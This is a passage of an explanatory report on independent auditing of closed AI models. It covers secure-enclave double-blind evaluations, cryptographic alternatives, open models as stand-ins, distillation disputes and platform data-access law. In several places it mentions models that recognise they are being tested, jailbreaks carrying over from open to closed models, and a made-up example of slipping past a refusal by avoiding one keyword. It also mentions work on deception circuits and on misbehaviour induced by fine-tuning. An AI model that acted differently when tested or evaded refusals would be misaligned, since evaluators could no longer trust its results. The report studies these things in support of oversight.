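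A developer could still game the test in other ways. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the best one's score. A developer could do the same with a double-blind test, without seeing the questions, if it received a score for each variant. The enclave also hides the questions only from the developer's staff, not from the model, which may recognise that it is being tested.

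### How an enclave shows what it is running

The chip creates a key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A cloud employee who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

That is no help if the software inside the enclave sends the data somewhere else, so users also need to know what software is running. The chip provides this through attestation, which works as follows:

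1. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
2. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed report also contains a random number that the user has just sent, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
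3. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the ones she expects. If they all match, she sends her data over an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

To know which fingerprints to expect, she needs the software's source code and a way to build exactly the same file from it. Someone she trusts can also rebuild it for her. If many people rebuild the software, one honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution.

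Attestation only covers what the system measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in an enclave system built for WhatsApp. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking its fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to make the system load harmful code, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

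An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind test has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle to explain how an enclave can do this. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both can read a short open-source program that compares two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person and then deletes everything. Once attestation shows that the enclave is running this program, they can safely enter their balances.

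The code that runs an AI company's model can also be a trade secret, so OpenMined lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. Such a list includes adding two grids of numbers but not sending data over a network. A tool called syft-restrict automatically checks that the hidden parts comply. The evaluator can then approve code she cannot fully read, because she knows the hidden parts cannot send her prompts out.

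### From launch to results

The table follows the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out, with Google as the model's owner.

| Step | What happens | What Google can see | What the evaluator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Google gathers the weights and the code that runs them; the evaluator gathers prompts and any scoring code | Its own material | Its own material |
| Launch | One party rents the enclave and starts it with PySyft | That the enclave is running, but not its memory | The same |
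| Attestation | Each party requests a signed report and checks it | The software's fingerprints | The software's fingerprints |
| Mock versions (optional) | Each party can upload a fake model or benchmark, so that the other can write code that fits | Fake prompts | A fake model |
| Upload | The weights, prompts and code travel to the enclave over encrypted connections | Not the prompts | Not the weights |
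| Approval | Each party reviews the other's code | The evaluator's code, apart from blacked-out parts | Google's code, apart from blacked-out parts |
| Run and release | The enclave runs the code once both have approved it, and sends the results to whoever they agreed on | Neither prompts nor answers | The model's answers |

The party that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other privileges, so the developer could, at least in principle, host the test without an unfair advantage.

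A diagram in the technical report shows only aggregate scores leaving the enclave, but in AVERI's run the full answers left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. Releasing the full answers is probably better for a safety test, since a human grader can judge ambiguous replies and notice problems that the scoring rules did not anticipate.

### Whom AVERI still had to trust

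In theory, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's protection. But in this pilot the cloud company also owned the model, so it had the most reason to want the prompts and ran the machine that hid them. The design can still work if the evaluator can check everything else independently. AVERI could not, for three reasons that Trask and colleagues acknowledge.

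The most serious limitation was that AVERI could neither inspect some of Google's proprietary code nor check it against the approved list. This code remained because rewriting Flash Lite to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering for the project, and AVERI knowingly accepted the limitation. The enclave's operating system is open source and outsiders have validated its build process, but they could not reproduce the exact builds because doing so requires private signing keys. Finally, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

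Isaac and colleagues say that they can "cryptographically verify" that both the model and the test data stay private. That seems fair for Google's weights, but it is too strong for the prompts. Cryptography can show which program ran, but not that the unread parts of it were harmless. Someone at Google determined to get the prompts could in principle have written the proprietary code to leak them secretly. There is no sign that anyone did, and it would have taken far more effort and bad faith than accidentally letting a log file into a training set. The pilot therefore protected AVERI well against accidental leaks, but less well against a dishonest developer.

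AVERI also had to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which made the processor and the graphics chip. Enclaves always require this trust because some of the lowest-level software is closed-source and the manufacturer vouches for the chip's signature.

Google had to trust the same hardware. It also had to trust AVERI's grading, because it could see neither the questions nor the answers. If a developer thinks an evaluator has marked a harmless answer as dangerous, it cannot check unless the evaluator reveals some of her secret prompts. A developer also needs examples to fix a fault, so an evaluator may have to reveal a few prompts whenever she finds a serious one.

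Everything known about the pilot comes from people who took part or from summaries of their reports. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. The report openly describes the pilot's weaknesses, but nobody outside the project has published a check of the set-up.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this test, which used no secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, instead of one of its own, and the UK institute replaced a confidential test with five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

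Each organisation kept its files on its own servers and published a mock version for the other to work with. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code. After both organisations reviewed and signed the code, the real files went to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, the rules for using each file and a shared log of everyone's actions, but it approved the test without seeing the dataset. Only the researcher who started the test received the results.

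In the trial, the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, but Anthropic would probably not have accepted it for Claude. The 2026 method of blacking out code is meant to solve this problem, though Google relied partly on proprietary code that nobody outside could check.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of that time. The total leaves out the earlier work of setting up servers and opening firewalls. Even without that work, people's time was the bottleneck in this test, which used a tiny model and five questions.

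The rehearsal was better than the Gemini test in one respect, because its enclave ran on a cloud that belonged to neither the developer nor the evaluator, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. A future test could use this arrangement for a model as valuable as Gemini if the developer were willing to send its weights to a competitor's cloud.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and computing on encrypted data

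Enclaves require trust in the chipmaker. Cryptographers have ways to do without it, but each method solves a different part of the evaluator's problem.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could publish a commitment c to its weights w, which works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the developer from changing them later. When an evaluator sends a prompt x and gets the answer y, the developer would add a proof of this statement:

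"I know weights w that match c, and running the model with w on x gives y."

The evaluator can check the proof without seeing w. If customers' answers came with proofs for the same c, everyone would know that the tested and deployed models were identical, which would resolve Bucknall and colleagues' concern about versions. The proof protects the weights and would expose cheating by the developer, but it cannot keep a test set secret from the developer, who runs the model and therefore has to read the prompt.

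Hiding the prompts as well requires **secure multi-party computation** or **homomorphic encryption**. A simple form of multi-party computation splits each secret number into two shares that add up to it and gives one to each of two computers. For example, 7 might become 52 and −45. Neither share reveals the number by itself. To add two hidden numbers, each computer adds its own shares, without revealing either number. Multiplication is harder because the computers have to exchange data, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token it writes. Homomorphic encryption avoids this exchange by computing directly on encrypted numbers, but each operation is far slower than an ordinary one.

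For large language models, all three methods typically need many times the computing power of an ordinary run, whereas NVIDIA measured an overhead of a few per cent for enclaves. The three methods are more practical for simpler calculations. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* presents enclaves and cryptographic protocols as two established ways to combine data from many phones, but that task only requires a sum, the easy case in the example above.

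*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists enclaves, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs among the technologies that OpenMined's infrastructure draws on. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined says that the components of this privacy technology are mature but have been hard to combine into practical infrastructure. OpenMined used enclaves when it had to protect a real proprietary model. That is the right choice for now, though a zero-knowledge proof that took little enough compute would be a useful addition because it could link the tested model to the deployed one.

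### How far the copy was a digital twin

The copy in the enclave was made from Google's real weights, so it is closer to the original than any stand-in model can be. In most other respects, it falls short of a digital twin.

Trask and colleagues describe the weights and the Google software that served them, but do not mention the filters, system prompt or tools that surround Gemini in Google's products. Unless Google also loaded these into the enclave, AVERI tested the model and not the deployed system. The difference matters for a benchmark like AILuminate, which MLCommons designed to assess the risks of AI products. If the model answers a question about self-harm badly in the enclave, a filter in the app might catch the question, or a system prompt might make the answer worse.

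AVERI also had limited ways to confirm that the weights in the enclave were those behind the public API. The attestation that Trask and colleagues describe identifies the software in the enclave, but Google supplied the weights separately. AVERI could have sent some of AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the copy and the API and compared the answers with the statistical tests described earlier. This check would have required few resources and would not have exposed any of the reserve prompts.

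The evaluators had only black-box access to the copy, so the pilot gave them more privacy than an ordinary customer has, but no deeper view of the model. An enclave does not rule out white-box tests. However, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* points out that enclaves disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, so no one can monitor or alter the program as it runs. An evaluator who wants to record activations would have to write this into her code beforehand and get the developer to approve it.

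The copy was not synchronized with any other system, which makes it a digital model in the engineers' typology. It existed only for the length of the test. The procedure ends with the enclave's shutdown, and no participant has described later updates or a continuing service.

### What a standing service would need

To keep such a copy useful, the developer would have to load every new version soon after release and prove to evaluators that it had done so. The enclave could take a fingerprint of the weights as well as the software, and the public service could run in enclaves that report the same fingerprint. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype along these lines that runs benchmarks inside an enclave and lets users verify that they are interacting with a compliant model. Serving every customer from an enclave is a lot to ask of a company, but it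 is not absurd when the computing overhead is under 5%.

The service would also need the filters, system prompt and tools. Tools are difficult to include because a model inside the enclave cannot search the live web without revealing part of the test, and the enclave protects prompts by restricting what can leave it. Evaluators would have to put simulated websites and databases inside the enclave.

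Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could help with tests of dangerous cyber abilities, because a model that tampered with its own weights or software would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop. This seems optimistic, since the system they describe measures software as it loads. A later change in memory would presumably go undetected unless measurement continued after loading.

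Larger models need several chips at once. The non-profit Pour Demain used enclaves from the company Tinfoil to test GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Tinfoil (2026) reports an overhead of 33–38% with an interpretability tool from the UK institute attached, which is much more than 5% but bearable for an occasional audit. The experiment showed that white-box tests can run inside enclaves at this scale. Because the model was open, it could not show whether a developer would agree to such tests on a closed one. OpenMined also warned in a 2024 report that, in a cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of a model.

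Evaluators may be able to query the training data separately. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a project that used PySyft to examine a non-public training dataset hosted by the research group EleutherAI without revealing its contents.

Approvals would have to become much faster. Any change to the approved software alters its fingerprint, so frequent updates mean frequent reviews. Developers and evaluators could agree in advance on a standard set of test programs, which would leave only the changed parts to review. Participants in the 2024 trial asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which lets users see that a connection is secure without reading the certificates. Trask and colleagues now call this the eventual goal for the industry.

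Secret prompts also make it harder to catch a dishonest evaluator misusing the model, because the developer has no session logs to read. An automatic alarm inside the enclave would not solve this, because genuine safety tests would set it off constantly. The developer would have to vet evaluators beforehand and rely on contracts. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) similarly proposes using enclaves alongside on-site testing and legal measures.

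Someone would also have to run the service, preferably on hardware that the developer does not control. AVERI is an unlikely candidate, since Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a research institute whose audit pilots aim to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". He has since suggested paying for audits from a pooled industry fund, or making companies pay without letting them choose the auditor. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on using PySyft for AI evaluations. This work may produce shared standards, but it does not commit either organization to running the service.

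Demand for audits is likely to grow, because from January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits. According to MINT Research, Tryens argues that such rules require security and privacy but include little guidance on how to achieve them. A company could therefore satisfy an auditor with documents and interviews, without loading a model into an enclave.

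## Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

An evaluator who cannot get a copy of a closed model, even in an enclave, can use a stand-in model instead. Unlike a digital twin, a stand-in receives no data from the original. The statistical tests that compare two endpoints would also immediately show that it is a different model. Its value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original on the evaluator's particular question.

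### Imitating a proprietary score

Long before chatbots, auditors used imitation models to study the secret formulas that companies sell for scoring defendants or borrowers. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to do this without querying the formula, using only a table of people's features, their scores, and what happened to them later.

From this table they trained two models. The mimic model learns to reproduce the secret score, and the outcome model learns to predict the real event, such as a new offence. Both have the same form:

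risk = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(race) + h₃(prior offences) + …

Each h is a curve showing how much one feature adds to the risk. Some versions also add terms for pairs of features. Because both models are sums, an auditor can subtract one from the other, feature by feature. If the mimic's curve is higher than the outcome model's for some group, the secret score rates that group as riskier than the recorded outcomes warrant.

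Tan and colleagues checked the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a simple formula for the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon, which gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other signs. The mimic recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score. The police said it used eight of the 16 features in the data, and the mimic gave weight only to those eight.

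Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a score from the loan company Lending Club. For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models treated prior offences largely the same way. But the mimic model assigned higher risk to African Americans, and lower risk to white people, than the outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues note that the outcomes may also reflect past discrimination.

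Tan and colleagues could not imitate COMPAS well. Even the most flexible models they tried had a typical error of about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. To find out why, they checked whether the mimic and the outcome model made their largest errors on the same people, which would happen if the data lacked a feature that COMPAS used and that also helped to predict reoffending. The two models' errors were weakly but clearly correlated for COMPAS (about 0.1), while the correlation was close to zero for the other three scores. The racial gap is therefore a reason to investigate COMPAS further, but it does not establish how the formula treats race.

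Auditors who can query a model can now build much closer imitations of it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that a language model wrote imitations of 32 clinical models from queries alone, and that these explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's imitations. The language model did worst on neural networks. Its imitations had a median of 128 terms, which is short enough for an auditor to read through.

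Nobody can write a chatbot as 128 terms, because it accepts any text as input. An evaluator who wants a stand-in for one usually has to take an existing open model and hope it works similarly.

### How Surrogate Fidelity compared open and closed models

In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta tested that hope by comparing 11 models: four each from the Llama and Qwen families, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran five themselves and reached the other six through APIs, including three large Llama models that they treated as closed even though the weights are public.

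The main task was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. The others were WinoGrande (choosing the word that completes a sentence), ANLI (deciding whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice reading questions). All four have few possible answers, so an API that returns the probabilities of only the most likely tokens usually includes those answers.

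For each question, they calculated the model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

This number reveals something exact about the inside of a closed model. The model ends its computation with a list of numbers z and gives each token t a score z · u_t, where u_t is a fixed list for that token. The log probability is that score minus a constant C, which is the same for every token and which an outsider cannot work out from a few probabilities. Subtracting one log probability from the other removes C:

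ℓ = z · (u_true − u_false)

An outsider therefore learns how far z points towards "true" and away from "false", though nothing about its other directions.

Chlenski and colleagues then compared pairs of models on three levels. For predictions, they compared log-odds on the same questions. For attributions, they removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which shows how much the answer depended on that sentence. For internal mechanisms, they looked at which words each open model attended to and how its final list z changed when they removed a sentence. They also tested whether one model's attention predicted another model's attributions.

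The table gives the median r² on BoolQ. An r² of 1 means that a straight-line fit predicts one model's numbers perfectly from the other's, and 0 means that the fit doesn't help predict them.

| Signal | Two open models | One open, one closed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.650 | 0.669 | 0.718 |
| Attributions | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | – | – |
| How far z moves | 0.843 | – | – |
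| Whether z moves towards "true" or "false" | 0.201 | – | – |
| One model's attention against the other's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Models agreed much more on answers than on which sentences supported them. Random variation in the APIs cannot explain the low figure for attributions, because repeat runs showed that this variation would still allow an r² of about 0.91 for the noisiest pair. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168, while agreement on predictions stayed at about 0.72. Across all benchmarks, predictions agreed more closely than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

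The paper's own checks complicate this comparison, though. Two models that are usually right will both have high log-odds on true statements and low log-odds on false ones, which produces a high r² even if their confidence is otherwise unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", agreement on predictions fell to 0.498, not far above the 0.428 for attributions. Among those whose correct answer is "false", it was 0.407 for predictions and 0.429 for attributions. A high score for predictions therefore mostly shows that two models give the same answers, which an evaluator could have learned by counting how often their answers match.

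Changing the system prompt produced even less agreement. On 400 ANLI questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an r² of 0.84 for their predictions, but only about 0.10 for how those predictions shifted under new system prompts. These two models come from the same company, so evaluators have little reason to expect an unrelated open model to show how a closed one responds to new instructions.

### The same answers for different reasons

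A made-up example shows why this matters for safety tests. Two models receive the message "My neighbour plays loud music. I want to hurt him. How do I make an explosive?" Each model gives the message a score and refuses if the score is positive. Model A's score depends only on the word "explosive", and model B's depends only on the stated wish to hurt someone.

| Sentence removed | Model A | Model B |
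|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | +3 |
| "My neighbour plays loud music." | +3 | +3 |
| "I want to hurt him." | +3 | −3 |
| "How do I make an explosive?" | −3 | +3 |

Suppose open model A refuses any message that contains the word "explosive", and closed model B refuses any message that mentions a harmful purpose. If every harmful message in the test set contains both cues and every harmless message contains neither, the two models will have identical scores, and A's scores will predict B's with an r² of 1. An evaluator who uses A as a stand-in for B would then wrongly conclude that an attacker can get round B's refusal by avoiding the word "explosive". She would also miss B's weakness, which is that it helps anyone who doesn't mention a harmful purpose.

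### What similar internals show

The most surprising result is that open models attended to much the same words, but their attention barely predicted whether a sentence pushed another model's answer towards "true" or "false". It predicted the size of the effect slightly better, with an r² of about 0.2. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access–validity inversion", because the signals that required access to a model's internals were worse evidence than removing sentences through an API.

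The distance that z moved also looked similar across models, but much of that agreement came from removing parts of the instructions, which disturbs every model strongly. The r² was 0.843 overall but 0.599 for sentences in the passage alone. Chlenski and colleagues did not test finer methods, such as tracing the circuit behind a behaviour, so their result is a warning about attention and other coarse measures, not about all work on internals.

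Other research on open models suggests that similar internals can be misleading. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model seemed to settle on an answer, but 0.274 in the later layers. Untrained models with random weights scored higher on average than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from the models' design rather than their training. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found that attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model uses, differed between retrained copies of the same design, most of all in the middle layers.

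However, there is also strong evidence that interpretability tools can transfer between models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved such tools between 110 pairs of open models. One tool was a refusal direction, a pattern of activations that makes a model refuse even harmless requests when researchers add it. To transfer it, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%, while random directions had almost no effect.

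This does not contradict the Meta results, because Armstrong and colleagues learned how to translate between two models instead of assuming that findings carry over unchanged. Learning the translation and using the tool afterwards both require the closed model's activations, which no ordinary API provides. The method would be useful to an evaluator with white-box access but little time, since she could prepare her tools on an open model and use her time with the closed one to fit the translation.

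### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

A stand-in can work better on some questions than its average suggests. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, relied most on the same sentence of a passage as GPT-4o when answering a question. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the two models shared their most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Guessing would have found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time in the top third, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have found it 63% of the time.

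An evaluator can do this ranking without access to the closed model, so she can tell in advance where the stand-in is most likely to be right. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict this. The ranking worked for all six models behind APIs, but mainly on questions that Qwen answered "true", where one sentence often states the answer.

The stand-in was least useful for studying the closed model's mistakes. When a model behind an API answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two had the same most influential sentence only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. They matched much more often when Qwen made the same mistake, but an evaluator who doesn't know the right answer cannot tell which case applies.

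### Checking a stand-in against current models

These measurements require log probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which provide none. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, of the closed models tested, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned usable log probabilities. Most of the closed models that outsiders can check a stand-in against are therefore old.

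Counting a model's answers is a poor substitute for reading its log-odds directly. If the log-odds are 10, the model gives the less likely answer about once in 22,000 tries, so an evaluator would need a huge number of queries to notice a change from 10 to 9. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ sometimes exceed 30. An evaluator who can only count answers can still check whether removing a sentence reverses the answer, but will miss smaller effects.

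An open model that passes as a stand-in can also go out of date. Gemini gave identical results in five repeat runs, but its attributions in those runs had a correlation of only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. The researchers put the difference down to changes in the service. An open model's agreement with a closed one would therefore need regular rechecking, as a twin's would.

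### Claims that a stand-in can support

A stand-in is most useful for developing tests. On an open reasoning model, an evaluator can run experiments like the one on o3 herself. If removing the model's remarks about being tested makes it behave worse, she can form a hypothesis about closed models and design a test for it that works through an API. She can also find faults in her scoring rules before using them in a short pre-release window.

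Some failures carry over from open models to closed ones, such as the jailbreaks found on open models that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An evaluator can check whether an attack carries over by trying it on the closed model. If it works, she has shown the flaw in the closed model directly, even if the open model is a poor match for it in other ways.

Open models can also help supervise closed ones without resembling them. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, had an open model read each action that a closed AI agent proposed and judge from its own probabilities whether the action was correct. On a set of 139 hard coding solutions, the open model ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 82.5% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the agent's stated confidence. Across five easier data sets, a smaller open model was only slightly better than the agent. The method failed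 on a benchmark where the agent's main fault was leaving out necessary actions, because there was no action to judge.

### Claims that it cannot support

Clean results from a stand-in, however many there are, cannot show that the closed model lacks a rare behaviour. If the stand-in gives 30,000 good answers, they put a statistical limit only on its own failure rate. Even a common behaviour can be missing from most of the obvious candidates. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code to see whether they would start to misbehave more broadly. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. OpenAI's two open models showed no significant effect, so an evaluator using either as a stand-in would not have detected the behaviour.

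Claims about mechanisms face the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a search for "deception circuits" can miss them even in a simplified copy trained to imitate the original model's activations, because two networks can produce the same output by different calculations. An unrelated open model was not trained to imitate the closed model at all, so the absence of such a circuit there is even weaker evidence that the closed model lacks one.

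Stand-ins are also poorly suited to studying the effects of a company's private safety training. Chlenski and colleagues found that Qwen models clearly separated true statements from false ones only after instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before that, their log-odds stayed near zero at every size. If later training affects even answers to reading questions this much, it probably affects refusals more, and closed developers do not publish the data they use for it. An open model also lacks the classifiers used around the closed one.

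### Distillation and its legal limits

An evaluator could try to get a closer match by training an open model on the closed model's answers. This is distillation, the technique Tan and colleagues used on risk scores, but for language models it faces legal and commercial obstacles. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. An auditor does not intend to compete, but a general imitation good enough to reveal how a closed model behaves would also be useful to a competitor.

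Researchers often cannot tell what companies' terms allow. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found large differences between companies and wording so vague that researchers have to guess what a company intends. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed for red-teaming would help only if it also covered training on outputs.

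A dispute with Chinese developers has made companies less likely to give researchers the benefit of the doubt. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to Congress. US officials have since threatened sanctions over what they call industrial-scale distillation.

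China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry has a point about the technique. According to *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026), Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and Elon Musk told a US court that AI companies generally do it. But Anthropic is complaining about fake accounts and copying by competitors, and the fact that distillation is common does not excuse either.

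Evaluators face a practical problem because collecting a large, varied set of answers looks much the same whether the purpose is to audit a model or to build a rival product. OpenAI has also told Congress that Chinese developers extracted its models' chains of thought, which gives it a commercial reason to keep hiding them from everyone.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that distillation is legal and can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. An auditor might do better to build a narrower imitation, such as a small, transparent model that predicts only which medical questions a chatbot will refuse. It would be of little use to a competitor, and the auditor could check it against fresh answers from the API. She would still need the provider's permission if its terms forbid all training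 on outputs.

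## Replicas of recommendation platforms

Social media companies keep their recommendation algorithms as private as AI companies keep their models, but researchers have designed more detailed digital twins of social media platforms than of commercial chatbots. These twins are simulated platforms in which artificial users watch, skip and share artificial posts. They usually don't contain the company's own ranking code, so their value depends on how much their builders know about the real service. This information has become harder to get since 2018.

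### What researchers can no longer collect

*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compares researchers' access to four companies' data before and after the companies restricted their APIs, using evidence through December 2024.

| Company | Earlier access | Access at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 million posts a month through an academic programme | $100 a month for 10,000 posts, or $5,000 for 1 million |
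| Reddit | Unlimited | $0.24 per 1,000 API calls, or about $12,000 a year for 50 million |
| TikTok | None | A research API, with approval case by case |
| Meta | 200 requests an hour | Free for approved academics, but without CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Meta closed |

Even researchers who paid for access could not get some of the records that auditors most need. No company's research programme showed how much its algorithm had amplified a post. Researchers also couldn't see posts that moderators had removed, and the platforms' incompatible rules made it hard to follow a coordinated campaign across them. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook's own researchers had found that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls who already had concerns about it. No API gave outsiders the data they would have needed to measure this.

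All four companies gave commercial partners much more data, which weakens the argument that privacy required the restrictions. Burnat and Davidson also point out that the companies tended to introduce new restrictions within six months of new AI features. This is weak evidence of a connection, since these companies launch AI features often and had other reasons to restrict access, such as the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in 2018.

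### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month. These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and share data with researchers (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

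Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data, as *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains. Since 2023, eligible researchers have had a right to data already public on the platform. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data, which could include records of amplification and removed posts. Burnat and Davidson found that none of the four companies fully complied with Article 40, but their evidence predates the second route.

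The first route, access to public data, has already been difficult. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. The German news site Netzpolitik reported in *Digital Services Act* that X had approved only about 5% of researchers' requests. Under the Commission's decision, a wait of more than two months counts as undue delay, and eligible researchers may scrape public data without the platform's permission.

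In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free API access and process their applications faster. *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit. There is reason to wait for that audit before judging the plan a success. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) notes that X had not granted direct access to any researcher whose application appears in a public tracker.

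The DSA's annual audits are not yet a good substitute for researchers' own access. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) examined the audit reports and found that the audits used inconsistent methods and lacked advanced techniques for testing complex algorithms.

In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services with these extra duties, and it classes ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI will therefore have to share data about ChatGPT with researchers. Researchers may get little from the route for public data, because most conversations with a chatbot are private.

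### A digital twin of a short-video platform

Even with better data, outsiders can't run the same experiment on a recommendation system twice, because what the system shows depends on each user's history and on everyone else's reactions, and both keep changing. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes two experiments on TikTok. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up hundreds of automated accounts and found that the app drew them into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment later that year and did not find the effect.

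In a simulation, researchers can restart from identical conditions and change a single rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, built one for services like TikTok out of four smaller twins:

| Twin | What it records | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| User | Each simulated person's traits, tastes and memory | Chooses actions such as watching, posting or leaving |
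| Content | Each video's category, length, quality scores and view counts | Creates videos as sets of numbers and labels, without images |
| Interaction | Settings for how viewers behave | Works out how one viewer reacts to one video |
| Platform | Ranking rules, logs and trends | Chooses what each user sees and promotes successful videos |

The twins exchange messages such as "video watched" through a shared log. Each twin responds to the messages that concern it and changes only its own records, so researchers can replay a run or replace one twin without changing the others.

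Suppose a simulated creator posts a pet video. The content twin gives it a length of about 12 seconds and a "hook strength", a score for how well it grabs attention. The platform twin shows it to a small test audience. For each viewer, the interaction twin first calculates the chance that she skips the video within three seconds:

P(skip) = σ(α / hook strength + β / attention span + ε)

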